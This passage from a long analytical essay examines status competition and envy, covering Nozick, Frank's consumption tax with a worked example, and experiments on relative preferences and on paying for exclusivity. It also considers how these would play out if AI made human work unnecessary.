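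Improving everyone's abilities would not solve the problem. Leon Trotsky predicted that under communism the average person would rise to the level of Aristotle or Goethe. Nozick replied that people at that level would think they were nothing special. Equalizing incomes might not help either, because people could start comparing looks, intelligence or athletic skill, and different people would feel inferior. Nozick worried that envy might even get worse if people differed in fewer ways, since more of them would do badly on every remaining measure.

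Nozick's remedy was for people to disagree about what matters. Suppose Carla gets 9 for singing and 3 for chess, while David gets 3 for singing and 9 for chess. If everyone gives singing 80% of the weight, Carla's overall score is 7.8 and David's is 4.2. If David gives chess 80% instead, he scores himself at 7.8 and Carla at 4.2, so each is ahead by their own standard.

A private standard would not give David status, which depends on what others think of him. Nozick therefore wanted people to find standards that some others shared, as members of a chess club do. But in the club, David has to compete with others who are good at chess. If a thousand people form a hundred clubs of ten, there are a hundred winners instead of one, but also a hundred people in last place.

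Joining several groups improves a person's odds of ranking high in at least one. If rank were random, someone in five groups of ten would have an 83% chance of being in the top three at least once. But rank isn't entirely random. *The Local Ladder Effect* (Anderson, Kraus and colleagues, 2011) surveyed 315 Americans about how much respect they had in their three most important groups. Those who reported high standing in one group tended to report it in the others. This may be because confident people rate themselves highly in every group. But if charm or energy helps everywhere, some people who lack them could end up near the bottom of every group.

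In Econlib's chapter *Envy*, the political philosopher Anthony de Jasay argues that people inclined to compare themselves with others will always find some inequality to resent. His argument makes Nozick's fear of running out of differences seem exaggerated, but it also weakens Nozick's remedy, because each new standard gives people another way to feel inferior.

Robert Frank's *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985) adds that a high position in a group can have a price. In standard theory, the economist David Friedman explains in *Robert Frank, Status, and Income Redistribution*, a worker who produces twice as much earns twice as much. According to a Cato Institute review, Frank argued that the best workers often earn much less than the value of what they produce, and the worst workers more.

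Suppose one worker produces 120 and another 80, but their employer pays them 110 and 90. The first gives up 10 for the pleasure of outranking a colleague, and the second gets 10 for putting up with low rank. Such pay could have other causes, including the difficulty of measuring each person's output. But Frank's reasoning applies to any group that people are free to leave, since those at the bottom need a reason to stay. A club that paid no wages would have to offer them company, instruction or fun.

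New groups may appear when the old contests become too damaging. *Polycentric status contests* uses an economic model to predict that markets will tend to break up the most damaging contests into competing hierarchies, while governments often protect a single hierarchy. But small groups can also admire harmful things, as street gangs do. In *Some Status Games Are Worth Playing*, the writer Rob Henderson says it is better for ambitious people to want an expensive handbag than to want to police other people's opinions.

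### Does success in a small group protect people?

The chess club would do David little good if he still felt like a failure whenever he thought about the rest of society. *The Local Dominance Effect in Self-Evaluation* (Zell and Alicke, 2010) reports a relevant experiment in which students took a verbal reasoning test in groups of five and then received invented results. Some were told they had come first in their group but had beaten only 32% of a much larger sample of students. Others were told they had come last but had beaten 84%. The students told they had come first rated themselves more highly and felt better, although they had supposedly done much worse.

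The students understood the statistics. In a follow-up study, about 80% said they would rather know how they compared with the large sample than with their own small group. But when students received both comparisons, the one with their own group had more influence on how they felt.

But students who knew only their rank in the large sample reacted to it about as strongly as others reacted to their rank in a small group. These were also short-term reactions to invented scores on a test that mattered little to anyone. More realistic evidence comes from schools in more than 35 countries, where students of equal ability tend to think less of their academic ability when their schoolmates are stronger.

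The effect also occurs in much larger groups. Lesick and Zell (2023), in *Race-Ethnicity and the Big-Fish-Little-Pond Effect in the United States*, gave 213 Black and white adults invented results for themselves and their racial group. People told that they had done well in a group that did badly rated themselves more highly than people told that they had done badly in a group that did well. Some earlier studies found a weaker effect among people who identified strongly with their group, but Lesick and Zell did not.

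Outside the laboratory, low rank in the wider society still seems to matter. *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being* (2026) used surveys of over 90,000 people in 109 countries. In 80% of the countries, well-being was more closely associated with income rank within the country than with income itself. The association with rank was over three times as strong in the most materialistic countries. Most respondents presumably had friends, colleagues or hobbies, but these did not make national income rank irrelevant.

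Anderson and colleagues found that respect in face-to-face groups predicted well-being better than income or education did. When they followed 116 business students from shortly before graduation until nine months afterward, changes in respect went along with changes in well-being. In a separate experiment, people prompted to think of themselves as more respected reported higher well-being. But Ynetnews' *How comparative social standing can boost our self-esteem* notes that a later study failed to replicate a 2012 finding that status affects well-being, apparently Anderson and colleagues' finding. In newer experiments, American students felt better when they had high standing and also when others in their group had low standing. Small groups may therefore make their high-status members feel better partly at the expense of other members.

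Local success probably softens the effect of low rank in society without canceling it, perhaps most when people cannot easily see the wider ranking. In 2001 Norway made everyone's income easy to look up online. *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (Perez-Truglia, 2020) found that this widened the happiness gap between richer and poorer people by 29%. Norway later ended anonymous searches, and searches fell considerably, according to BloombergQuint's *Making Tax Returns Public Doesn't Always Serve the Public Good*. A modest rule can therefore reduce comparison without changing anyone's income.

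### Games in a world without needed work

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024), a philosopher best known for warning about dangerous AI, asks what people would do if AI were safe and nothing practical required human effort. According to Hammerton's (2024) review, also titled *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom considers the loss of jobs a fairly shallow problem, one that a culture could deal with by teaching people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation. The deeper problem would come if machines could also keep people fit while they slept and put knowledge directly into their brains, because even exercise and study would then serve no practical purpose. One of Bostrom's answers is "artificial purpose", in which AI designs challenges for people to take on.

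According to The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*, Bostrom distinguishes competition that everyone would be better off stopping from competition that is valuable in itself, such as sport. Interest in chess has grown since the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Chess players evidently do not treat a machine as the villagers treated Jerry West, since they still care about beating other people even though a computer could beat them all.

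Scott Alexander doubts that sport would survive much more advanced technology. In his review of *Deep Utopia*, he imagines a computer that can predict exactly how much anyone could lift after a given course of training. Weightlifting would then be a dull test of who missed the fewest sessions. If people had robot bodies, the richest competitor could buy the best one and win. Sports already restrict drugs and equipment, so organizers could ban such advantages, but Alexander thinks it would become hard to agree on what counted as unfair.

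Other critics question whether people would have enough peace to play. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel notes that technology cannot let everyone come first or control other people. He thinks Bostrom discusses these limits but underestimates them. If some AI systems or people kept multiplying, everyone else would have to compete with those descendants for space and energy, even if they had no interest in competing. Schwitzgebel does not predict that this competition would be hostile, since evolution often rewards cooperation.

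The economist Robin Hanson objects that Bostrom's ideal life reflects the tastes of academics in rich Western countries. Bostrom has little to say about honor, victory over enemies or having a vast number of descendants, which many people have wanted. Hanson also doubts that people like us would remain rich, at peace and in full control of far more capable machines for long. His point about values is a serious problem for any plan to make competition harmless, because a chess title will not satisfy someone who wants to conquer a neighbor. A few such people could force everyone else to prepare for a fight.

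### Taxing display

Frank's other solution is to use taxes to make showing off more expensive. An invented example shows how this could work. Everyone has 100 to divide between private consumption, *p*, and visible display, *v*. A person's well-being is

ln(*p*) + ln(*v*/*V*),

where *V* is the average display. In a large population, one person's choice barely changes the average. An extra unit of private consumption is therefore worth 1/*p*, and an extra unit of display is worth 1/*v*. People spend until the two are equal, which means 50 on each. Everyone's display then equals the average, so nobody gains rank.

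Nobody gains by being the only one to cut display. Someone who cut it to 25 while everyone else stayed at 50 would have 75 for private consumption, but only half the average display. That person would be as badly off as someone with average display and only 37.5 for private consumption.

If the government puts a 200% tax on display, a unit of it costs 3 instead of 1. People now balance 1/*v* against 3/*p*, so they choose *p* = 3*v*. If the government returns the revenue equally, each person's spending on the two kinds of consumption, excluding tax, still totals 100, so 3*v* + *v* = 100, which gives *v* = 25 and *p* = 75. Each person pays 50 in tax and gets 50 back.

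| | Private consumption | Display | Revenue the government keeps | Display relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| 200% tax, revenue returned | 75 | 25 | 0 | 1 |
| 200% tax, revenue kept | 50 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 1 |

If the government returns the revenue, private consumption rises by half and nobody loses rank. If it keeps the revenue, private consumption and rank stay as they were, and it has 33.3 per person for public services. This reasoning is behind Frank's claim that a simple tax change could free $2 trillion to perhaps $4 trillion a year in the United States. He made the claim in *The Darwin Economy*, a 2011 talk about his book of that name.

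The example assumes that display is valuable only for the rank it brings, but a bigger car may also be more comfortable. Frank wants to tax everything a household spends, with higher rates for those who spend more, rather than have officials decide which purchases are for show. The tax would reduce waste only if much of what rich people gave up was display. Frank has conjectured that they would cut back first on huge houses and lavish celebrations, but admitted that he lacked detailed evidence.

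It is hard to tell which spending is about rank. Education, for example, is only partly a competition for rank, as Donald Hirsch argued. The economist David Henderson, writing for Econlib (2011), notes that Frank calls school quality "an inherently relative concept". If that were entirely true, Henderson argues, halving every school's budget would leave no student worse off, yet Frank never suggests it. Many luxuries probably also provide both rank and real benefits, so a high tax on them would take away some of those benefits.

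### What the tax cannot reach

The tax would do little to reduce competition for goods in fixed supply. Suppose ten families will pay $3 million each for a town's ten seafront houses. With a 200% tax, each seller receives $1 million and the government gets $2 million. The same families get the houses, and their rivalry continues. A Commonweal review of Frank's *Falling Behind* describes a similar contest, in which parents buy expensive houses to get their children into better schools. A tax might persuade them to buy smaller houses, but it would not create more places at the best schools.

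People could also show off in ways that tax authorities would not detect, such as having famous friends or skills that take years to learn. In the world that Alfano and Maffettone imagine, machine-made goods are free, so a percentage tax on them would raise nothing. People there compete by acquiring human time instead. A tax that reduced this competition would also reduce demand for carpenters and violin teachers. If all the display in the example consisted of human services, the tax would halve the amount of those services that people bought. A society that relied on status-seeking to keep people employed might therefore be unable to discourage it without putting some of them out of work.

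Rich people can avoid a national tax on their spending by moving that spending abroad. Rivalry between countries is even harder to tax, because there is no world government to tax states that compete through armies or prestigious space missions. A country that cut back alone would lose status, as a person who cut back on display alone would, and it might also be less safe.

Frank's tax would not discourage people from competing over wealth itself. A critical review by the Mises Institute notes that his plan exempts saving. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to turn wasteful spending into useful investment. But it would make saving more attractive to the patient rich, who Trammell expects will come to own most of the economy.

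People might also learn to want different things. *When Wanting the Best Is Bad* argues that people have a moral duty to reduce desires that only one person can satisfy, by changing both themselves and society. Nozick thought it makes sense to want to be as wise as possible, but odd to want to be the wisest person alive. But he doubted that any central campaign could stop people caring about a particular kind of rank, because they would compete over who contributed most to the campaign.

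### Having a say, or just keeping busy

Someone who joins a choir, practices every day and helps choose the music has agency over an important part of life, but that agency can feel greater than it is. Anderson and colleagues found that people who were more respected in their groups had higher well-being, partly because they felt more powerful. A popular singer could feel powerful among friends while having no influence over laws or the economy. Success in small groups might therefore make the loss of collective influence easier to bear and harder to notice. This is an inference, since Anderson and colleagues did not study political influence.

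Much depends on who runs the groups. Members who write their own rules, elect officers and settle disputes learn to make decisions together, and they can use that experience in politics, as members of churches and trade unions often have. People who only compete in challenges designed and refereed by AI get less of this practice. They may enjoy the challenges just as much, and some would reasonably prefer them, but they would be less prepared to object if the AI or its owners made a decision they disliked.

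Alexander observes that Bostrom barely discusses politics, although there would still be political questions to settle even if nobody lacked anything. For example, if people could climb Everest in a zone where no machine would rescue them, someone would have to decide whether the law should let climbers waive the right to change their minds and call for help. If citizens settled such questions, politics would be another contest in which people could earn respect, and its results would matter. But people might have no say in the rules they lived under if AI made these decisions, even if they had endless games to play.

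Frank's tax also depends on voters keeping some political power, since rich people who want to stand out may oppose it. Voters would have a better chance of passing it while governments still need their work and taxes.

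## How strongly people care about relative position

Each of the five positions depends on people caring about rank in a particular way. Status-seeking will keep many people employed only if ordinary households buy more human attention whenever others do. Wealth will concentrate as Trammell expects even if only a few people never tire of outdoing one another. Conflict requires people who would hurt a rival or who become hostile when others pass them. Voluntary dependence requires people who would rather give up control than fall behind. Attempts to make competition harmless will work best if people mostly compare themselves with those around them. Evidence that people care about status in general therefore does little to decide between the positions unless it also shows how much they would give up for rank and whom they want to outrank.

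### Paying for nothing but comparison

Most things people buy to impress others are also useful, which makes it hard to tell how much of the price is for status. Freer, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab*, avoided this problem by inventing a good with no practical use. They put 224 participants at the University of Essex into 56 groups of four, which stayed the same throughout. In each round, participants had a minute to drag sliders on a screen to their midpoints, and they earned a token worth 50 pence for each one they got right. They could keep their tokens or spend them on decals, which were digital pictures of the laboratory's logo that cost one token each and vanished at the end of the round. A buyer got nothing from them except a higher place in a table showing how many decals each member of the group had bought.

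In half of the sessions, the table listed the purchases without names, so participants could see where they stood but not who had bought what. Freer and colleagues call this the Jones treatment, after the phrase "keeping up with the Joneses". In the other half, the Veblen treatment, the table also showed each buyer's computer-generated nickname. After ten rounds, participants played five more in which everyone could also revise their purchase after seeing the table, and the computer randomly chose one of the four revisions to carry out.

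In the first ten rounds, participants bought no decals about 69% of the time. Average spending began at about 3.5 tokens and fell below 3 with nicknames and below 2 without them. Over these rounds, spending was about one token higher with nicknames, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that nicknames slowed the decline is stronger.

The change of rules had a much larger effect. The share of participants buying decals jumped from 27% in the tenth round to 73% in the eleventh, before anyone had revised a purchase, and was still 64% at the end. Freer and colleagues think restarting the game may explain part of the jump. Whatever the cause, the same people competed much more after a small change in the contest, so a single figure for how much people care about rank is unlikely to hold everywhere.

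In the last five rounds, participants who bought decals spent roughly one token more for each extra token that the other three spent on average. Their own earnings had almost no effect on how much they spent. If the same were true outside the laboratory, people whose incomes rose would not spend more on status unless their peers did, and status would take a shrinking share of their resources. Brekke and colleagues describe this outcome as one possible result of growth. But the experiment lasted less than an hour and did not test how people spend once they become rich.

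The stakes were also very low. Freer and colleagues paid participants for only one of the fifteen rounds, chosen at random, so a decal cost a buyer about 3 pence on average. The experiment shows that many people will pay something for pure comparison, but it doesn't show that they would give up much for it.

### Seven formulas

Economists have proposed many formulas for relative preferences, and Freer and colleagues used the decals to compare seven of them. In each, a person's well-being is

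*m* + φ,

where *m* is the money the person keeps and φ is the benefit or harm from comparison. The formulas for φ use the person's own spending on decals, *y*, the spending of each peer, *yᵢ*, and the peers' average, *ȳ*. A buyer keeps adding decals as long as one more raises φ by more than the token it costs.

| Theory | Formula for φ | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | *y* − *cȳ* | Any amount is as good as any other | No useful test |
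| Conformity | −*c*(*y* − *ȳ*)² | Everyone aims below the average, so spending fades away | Spending continued |
| Rank | *C*(*r*), which depends only on one's place *r* | Buyers spend one token more than the next person down | Most spent more than that |
| Envy and pride toward the average | *a*(*y* − *ȳ*) if ahead, *b*(*y* − *ȳ*) if behind | If *b* > 1 > *a*, everyone moves to the average | Differences did not shrink |
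| Envy and pride toward each peer | The average of *a*(*y* − *yᵢ*) or *b*(*y* − *yᵢ*) over all peers | People spend more when their peers are further apart | They seemed to spend less |
| Diminishing sensitivity toward the average | *V*(*y* − *ȳ*) | Buyers spend at least the average | About half spent less |
| Diminishing sensitivity toward each peer | The average of *V*(*y* − *yᵢ*) over all peers | Spending follows that of peers, but falls when they are further apart | Fitted best |

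In these formulas, *a* is the strength of pride in being ahead, and *b* is the strength of envy when behind. Economists usually assume that *b* is larger, meaning that falling a little behind hurts more than getting a little ahead pleases. The last two theories replace the straight lines of envy and pride with a curve, *V*, from prospect theory, which psychologists developed to explain how people feel about gains and losses:

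*V*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*ax*) if *x* is zero or more,

*V*(*x*) = −1 + e^(*bx*) if *x* is negative.

Here *x* is how far ahead the person is. Freer and colleagues draw the curve with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 1.8. With these values, a person gains 0.45 from being one token ahead of a peer and loses 0.83 from being one token behind. Being two tokens behind raises the loss only slightly, to 0.97, and nobody can lose more than 1 by comparison with any one peer. This flattening, called diminishing sensitivity, explains why peers who are far apart might have less influence than peers who are close together, even if their average spending is the same.

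The evidence against rank theory is less decisive than it looks. If people cared only about rank, someone who wanted to come third would buy exactly one more decal than the person in fourth. Only about a third of the buyers did this. Given a chance to revise, 370 out of 418 left their excess unchanged, 28 increased it and 20 reduced it. But the computer carried out only one revision in four and paid for one round in fifteen, so cutting a wasted token saved less than a penny on average, and participants who cared only about rank might not have bothered to do it.

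The evidence for diminishing sensitivity also has a measurement problem. The main measure of how far apart the peers were counts only the spending of those who bought more than the participant did, so someone who buys many decals automatically has fewer peers above them, which lowers the measure. Because most participants kept their original purchases, this could account for some of the negative relationship. Freer and colleagues also tried measures that ignore the participant's own purchase. With these, the relationship was still negative among the 63 purchases that participants revised, but it was at best borderline significant.

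Freer and colleagues chose the best theory by checking whether each theory's predictions had the right direction. They did not estimate how strongly anyone felt envy or pride. Their data support a tendency to keep up with peers more firmly than they support any exact formula for it.

### Envy of distant billionaires

If diminishing sensitivity is real, it affects how people would respond to enormous inequality. Suppose one unit on the curve is $10,000 of yearly spending, and a woman's neighbor spends one unit more than she does. With the same values of *a* and *b*, this comparison gives her a loss of 0.83. Spending another $20,000 a year would put her one unit ahead and turn the loss into a gain of 0.45. Comparing herself with a billionaire who spends a thousand units more gives her a loss of 1, but the same $20,000 would barely change that. She therefore has a strong reason to compete with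 the neighbor and almost none to compete with the billionaire.

She still envies the billionaire, who makes her feel slightly worse than the neighbor does. But she would feel no worse if the billionaire's fortune doubled, and no better if a tax took half of it. She would feel better only if the fortune fell almost to her own level. In this model, people far below the top are resigned rather than content. That fits Sheremeta's report that weaker players make less effort against stronger ones, and it suggests that growing fortunes at the top would not by themselves make most people compete harder.

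Pride also levels off as a person's lead grows, which counts against the prediction that status competition will concentrate wealth. Someone ten units ahead of a rival gains only about 0.0011 from moving one more unit ahead. In the earlier example of two billionaires, the one who saved had four times as much as the other after 50 years, and by then would have little reason to save more just to stay ahead. The race would continue only if other savers kept close behind. However, Trammell's prediction requires only a few such people, and average behavior in a laboratory is weak evidence about whether they exist.

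This extends the curve far beyond the data, because nobody in the experiment could be more than 50 tokens behind. Distance may also depend on what people see. A billionaire who appears on someone's phone every day might feel closer to them than their neighbors do.

### What people say they prefer

Surveys have asked whether people would accept less in order to have more than others. In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked faculty, students and staff at Harvard's school of public health whether they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with the same prices in both cases. About half chose the smaller income. When the choice was about vacation time, far fewer accepted less in order to have more than others. If free time matters as little for status as these answers suggest, people with plenty of it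 might still compete over other things.

People only said they would give up $50,000, though, and they lost nothing by saying so. The question also prompts a comparison that people might not make when they choose a real job. Some may have ignored the instruction about prices and assumed that anyone who earns half as much as everyone else will end up with the worst house. They would then want a higher relative income for what it buys rather than for the rank itself, just as people who bid for a seafront house may simply want to live by the sea.

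Studies of happiness avoid hypothetical choices, but they have trouble isolating the effect of comparison. In *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005), Erzo Luttmer found that Americans with the same income reported being less happy when their neighbors earned more. An increase in neighbors' earnings was associated with about as large a fall in happiness as an equal cut in a person's own income. But rich neighbors may also pay for better schools, push up rents, or lead others to expect higher incomes themselves. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) uses Gallup surveys to separate such effects. It found that well-being was higher in American ZIP codes with higher median incomes, but lower in metropolitan areas with higher median incomes.

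The most serious objection is that relative position may change how people rate their lives without changing how they feel. Someone who learns that others are doing better may feel exactly as before but decide that "very happy" must describe a life better than theirs, and so give a lower rating. This objection applies even to careful studies of such ratings, and only evidence about what people do can answer it.

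### When people learn what others earn

Changes in what people know about one another's incomes are a better test of how much people care about relative position than differences between neighborhoods, because schools and rents stay the same. Perez-Truglia studied one such change, when Norway's public tax records became easy to access, and found that it widened the gap in happiness between richer and poorer people and widened the gap in life satisfaction by 21%.

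In 2008 the *Sacramento Bee* newspaper put the salaries of California's public employees online. For the experiment in *Inequality at Work* (2011), Card, Mas and colleagues emailed a random selection of staff and faculty at three University of California campuses to tell them about the website, then surveyed everyone a few days later. The email raised the share who had used the site from 19% to nearly 50%.

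Employees paid less than the median for their department and type of job became less satisfied, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The share of them who said they were very likely to look for a new job rose by 4.3 percentage points, or about a fifth. These averages include the many people who received the email but never looked at the site, so the effect on those who did look was probably larger. People paid above the median became no more satisfied. Most of the harm was to the lowest-paid quarter, which supports the idea that envy is stronger than pride.

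The results suggest that workers care about rank, because workers who did not might have welcomed the news that colleagues earned more as a sign that a raise was possible. Intending to look for another job is also harder to dismiss as people using a rating scale differently, and Card and colleagues found some suggestive evidence that low-paid employees left more often. Only about a fifth of employees answered the survey, although those who received the email and those who did not were similar in age, pay and length of service.

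At the Los Angeles campus, 87% of the people whom the email prompted to visit the site looked up colleagues in their own department, while only about a quarter looked up the university's high-profile employees. This is direct evidence that people are more curious about near rivals than about more prominent but distant colleagues. Employees' satisfaction tracked their pay rank more closely than the size of the pay gap, whereas Freer and colleagues rejected theories based purely on rank. The two findings may be compatible, because the first concerns how people feel about their rank and the second how carefully they economize when buying a higher one. Low relative pay may also hurt because it suggests that an employer is unfair or does not value someone's work.

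Relative pay may affect how hard people work. *The Power of Positional Concerns* (2008) reports that professional athletes who earned less than average performed worse as the gap grew, especially on successful teams. Here too, players may take a low salary as a sign of what the club thinks of them.

Some evidence suggests that people do not always suffer when others get richer. Card and colleagues cite research by Peter Kuhn and others, who found that people did not become less happy when their neighbors won a lottery. Lottery prizes are unearned, so winning one doesn't make a neighbor look more capable. If this explains the finding, differences in wealth might hurt less once they no longer seem to reflect people's work.

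### A platinum card with the platinum removed

In *Status Goods*, Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues (2017) studied people spending their own money. An Indonesian bank offered its platinum credit card to high-income customers. The card came with a higher credit limit and access to airport lounges, so customers might have wanted it for those benefits alone. The researchers therefore had the bank offer the platinum card to some of the 835 customers in the experiment, and offer others a plain-looking card with the same benefits at the same price.

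Of those offered the platinum card, 21.0% accepted, compared with 13.7% of those offered the plain one. When the bank called back people who had refused the plain card and offered them a 25% discount, acceptance rose by only 3.7 percentage points. Status clearly mattered, but demand without it was still about two-thirds as high.

Customers who had the card were more likely to use it in places like restaurants, where others could see it. When they did, 48% gave up a discount or cash back that another of their cards offered. This makes it unlikely that they simply liked the design.

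In another experiment, the bank offered platinum cardholders a more expensive "diamond" card with the same functions. Of those who heard only the offer, 22% accepted, compared with 41% of those who also heard that people with lower incomes could now get a platinum card. The experiment included only 93 customers, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but the result matches Alfano and Maffettone's claim that people abandon a status symbol when it becomes common. However, the customers who switched chose another card that took no more human labor than the old one.

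Bursztyn and colleagues also asked some of 405 online participants to describe something that had made them proud. These participants were then less willing to pay for gift certificates from luxury clothing brands. A similar test with the bank's customers was too small to be conclusive. If people want status symbols partly to make up for low self-esteem, losing a valued job could make them compete harder, at least while others still have theirs. A respected place in a choir or a chess club could have the opposite effect.

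### Is status a basic motive?

These studies concern particular places and rewards. In *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) reviewed research from psychology, economics, anthropology and other fields to find out whether the desire for status is more general. They set four conditions for calling it fundamental. Satisfying the desire had to affect long-term health and well-being as well as passing moods. The desire had to lead to many kinds of behavior in different settings. People had to want status for its own sake and not just as a way to get something else, and the desire had to appear across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities.

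The review concluded that the desire for status meets all four criteria. People with more status tend to have higher self-esteem and better mental and physical health. People in general watch for changes in their standing, prefer groups in which they rank higher, and react strongly when someone threatens their position. The review also found that this desire is more than a wish to belong, since a group can like and accept someone it does not particularly admire.

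Other psychologists disagree that the desire for status is a basic human motive, and several well-known lists of such motives leave it out. They can point to findings that money, power and good looks do little to predict happiness. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland reply that none of these is status. By status they mean respect, admiration and voluntary deference, so a rich man whom nobody respects does not have it.

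This reply still treats the motive as fundamental but narrows what it can explain. The review leaves out studies of power, intimidation and income rank within a whole country, so its conclusion does not directly support the idea that people have a basic need to be richer than others. It fits better with the hope that they could win respect in other ways. A fundamental motive also need not be strong. Someone might care about respect all their life and still refuse to give up much comfort or freedom to get more of it.

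In their review, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland write that people give status to those who seem able and willing to help them reach their goals. They cite a university research group in which technical skill, not income, largely determined a person's standing. If an AI system gave better technical help than any colleague, that reason for respecting the most skilled researcher would weaken. Groups might then respect people for what members still wanted from one another, such as loyalty or humor. People still admire chess champions, which suggests that they can also respect a skill they have no practical use for.

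### If work no longer set rank

The findings about salaries are the most likely to change, because they concern people who do similar jobs and can see their pay as a judgment of their work. If everyone lived on capital or a public income, their income might no longer reflect on their work. The platinum card now shows that its owner has a high income, which often suggests success at work, but it might come to show only that the owner had rich parents. People could admire that less, or admire it as aristocrats once did.

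The tendencies to compare oneself with people nearby and to dislike being behind more than one enjoys being ahead seem more likely to last. They appear when the reward is a salary, and similar patterns appear in laboratory tests where the reward is a score or a decal. But the people studied all grew up in societies where most adults worked for a living.

Freer and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with money that participants have not earned. Everyone could receive the same amount, or some could receive more by chance. If people still matched their peers' spending, their behavior could not depend on showing how well they had done the task. Researchers could also help decide between the five positions by replacing the decals in some groups with an hour of a person's time, a public ranking of savings, a chance to reduce a rival's score, or AI advice that worked only if the buyer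 gave up the final decision. Larger payments would show how much people were willing to sacrifice.

An hour in a laboratory would still not show what happens when a whole community stops working. A stronger study would give every adult in randomly chosen towns enough money to live comfortably for many years, and compare them with similar towns where people had to earn the same income. In some towns of each kind, residents could look up one another's wealth. Researchers would record what people bought and how they spent their time, and ask whom they admired and whom they wanted to outdo. Even then, some residents might keep comparing themselves with people elsewhere who still had careers.

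## How much buyers pay for human origin

A desire to outrank others creates work only if people satisfy it by paying others to make or do things. They could bid for beaches, old paintings or company shares instead. Imas expects human work to be special among scarce things, while Trammell thinks it will be one of many. Experiments with real money and records of household spending offer some evidence on who is right.

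### Wanting what others cannot have

Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, propose that people value a thing more when someone else wants it and cannot get it. If a thing is worth *v* to its owner for its own sake, and *w* to an outsider who cannot have it, its total value to the owner is

*v* + α × max(*w* − *v*, 0),

where α measures how much the owner enjoys the outsider's unmet desire. The second term is zero unless the outsider wants the thing more than the owner does. Suppose a print is worth $4 to its owner and $6 to the outsider, and α is 0.5. The print is then worth $5 to the owner, but only $4 if the outsider can buy one too.

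In one experiment, Imas and Madarász offered 118 people at a university the chance to buy a custom T-shirt. In some sessions, the experimenter rolled a die in front of everyone to decide who would not be allowed to buy one. Those who still could offered a median of $5, compared with $2.50 in sessions that excluded nobody. The average offer was nearly 50% higher. In a second experiment, 274 people bid against each other for a single shirt. Barring two people at random from a group of six raised the average bid by nearly 60%, even though fewer people were bidding. Barring the people who had said they wanted the shirt least had much less effect.

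The effects were smaller in two anonymous online experiments, where participants bid for a print of a painting by one of the researchers. When 100 participants considered what they would pay if 40 of them could not buy the print, their median offer rose from $4 to $6. About half offered more, and 22% offered less. Among participants in the other experiment who knew that three strangers wanted the print at least as much as they did, offers were about 19% higher when all three might miss out than when only one might. Imas later wrote that willingness to pay roughly doubled, which is true of the median in the laboratory but not of the online results.

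The online experiments measure a desire to come out ahead of others rather than status itself, because someone who privately enjoys having what a stranger wanted gains no standing with others. The stakes were also only a few dollars, which the researchers had provided. But the experiments are good evidence that many people value exclusivity even when nobody is watching.

The four experiments are weaker evidence that people will value human work, because none of them varied who had made the goods. Exclusion could raise the price of a seafront house as easily as the price of a carpenter's chair. Imas and Madarász calculate that if each print cost at least $2 to supply, a seller would have earned more by turning away 40% of customers. A tutoring firm that could earn more the same way would have a reason not to hire more tutors, so exclusion might also keep a profession small.

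The formula also implies that exclusivity depends on outsiders wanting the thing. Online participants were not willing to pay more for the print when others might miss out on it, if they knew those others wanted it no more than they did. If AI tutors and companions left most people content, having a human one might not make anyone envious. Competition for rank can strengthen a taste for human service, but this evidence gives no reason to think it can substitute for that taste.

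### Human art and machine art

Graelin Mandel and Imas tested the link to human work more directly by having people bid for physical art prints described as involving different amounts of AI. According to Imas, being the only copy, rather than one of many, raised the value of human-made art by 44% and that of AI-made art by 21%.

Imas attributes the difference to AI making a work feel reproducible, however many copies exist. But the AI-made print still gained value from being unique, so exclusivity doesn't benefit only human makers. A seller who convinced buyers that a machine would never make another copy might recover some of the difference. Columbia Business School notes that one machine-made original, a portrait of Alan Turing by a robot called Ai-Da, sold for $1.08 million in November 2024, although much of the appeal may have been novelty.

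McGurk and Khachaturov report that in the same auctions, even slight AI involvement lowered a work's value disproportionately. A painter who used AI only to plan a composition might lose much of the premium by saying so, which gives artists a reason to hide their use of AI. If most artists use AI, few works may qualify as fully human.

People's opinions of AI work are a poor guide to what they will pay. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who consistently rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had written or helped write it. But Porter (2025), in *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?*, describes research by Martin Abel and Reed Johnson, who concluded that many consumers "seem unwilling to put their money where their beliefs are". Conlon and Schwardmann also found that buyers would not pay more for computer games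 with human designers.

These results may be compatible. A print can be one of a kind, but everyone who buys a story or a game gets the same thing, so human authorship cannot make a copy exclusive. If that explains the difference, painters and potters have better prospects than novelists and game designers.

### What richer households buy

In *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, the economist Joachim Hubmer used data on all consumer spending by American households to examine whether people buy more human labor as they get richer. Richer households spent a larger share of their budgets on goods and services that take a lot of labor to produce, so growth should raise demand for labor relative to capital. Yet labor's share of American income fell, because technology reduced the relative demand for labor by more.

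Buyers can shift their spending toward labor-intensive services while workers receive a smaller share of it. Suppose a family spends half its budget on services, where wages make up 80% of the price, and half on goods, where they make up 40%. Workers receive 60% of what the family spends. The family then gets richer and moves to 60% services and 40% goods, which raises the workers' share to 64%. But if new machines meanwhile cut wages to 25% of the price of goods, the workers' share falls to 58%.

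Hubmer's evidence supports both Imas's claim about the direction of people's tastes and Trammell's doubt that those tastes will outweigh opposing forces. But, like the estimates of structural change, it does not show that customers care who does the work. Restaurants, for example, are labor-intensive partly because they employ dishwashers, whom diners never see.

Spending is small where the human performer is clearly part of the product. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of American GDP, according to Trammell's essay for Forethought, and wages in the sector come to less than 0.6%. For those wages alone to reach 30% of GDP, they would have to grow about fiftyfold relative to the economy. The category is an imperfect measure because it includes casinos and gyms but leaves out film studios and record companies. Imas's wider relational sector is far larger, but it includes many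 jobs that people do today because machines cannot.

### Champions and everyone else

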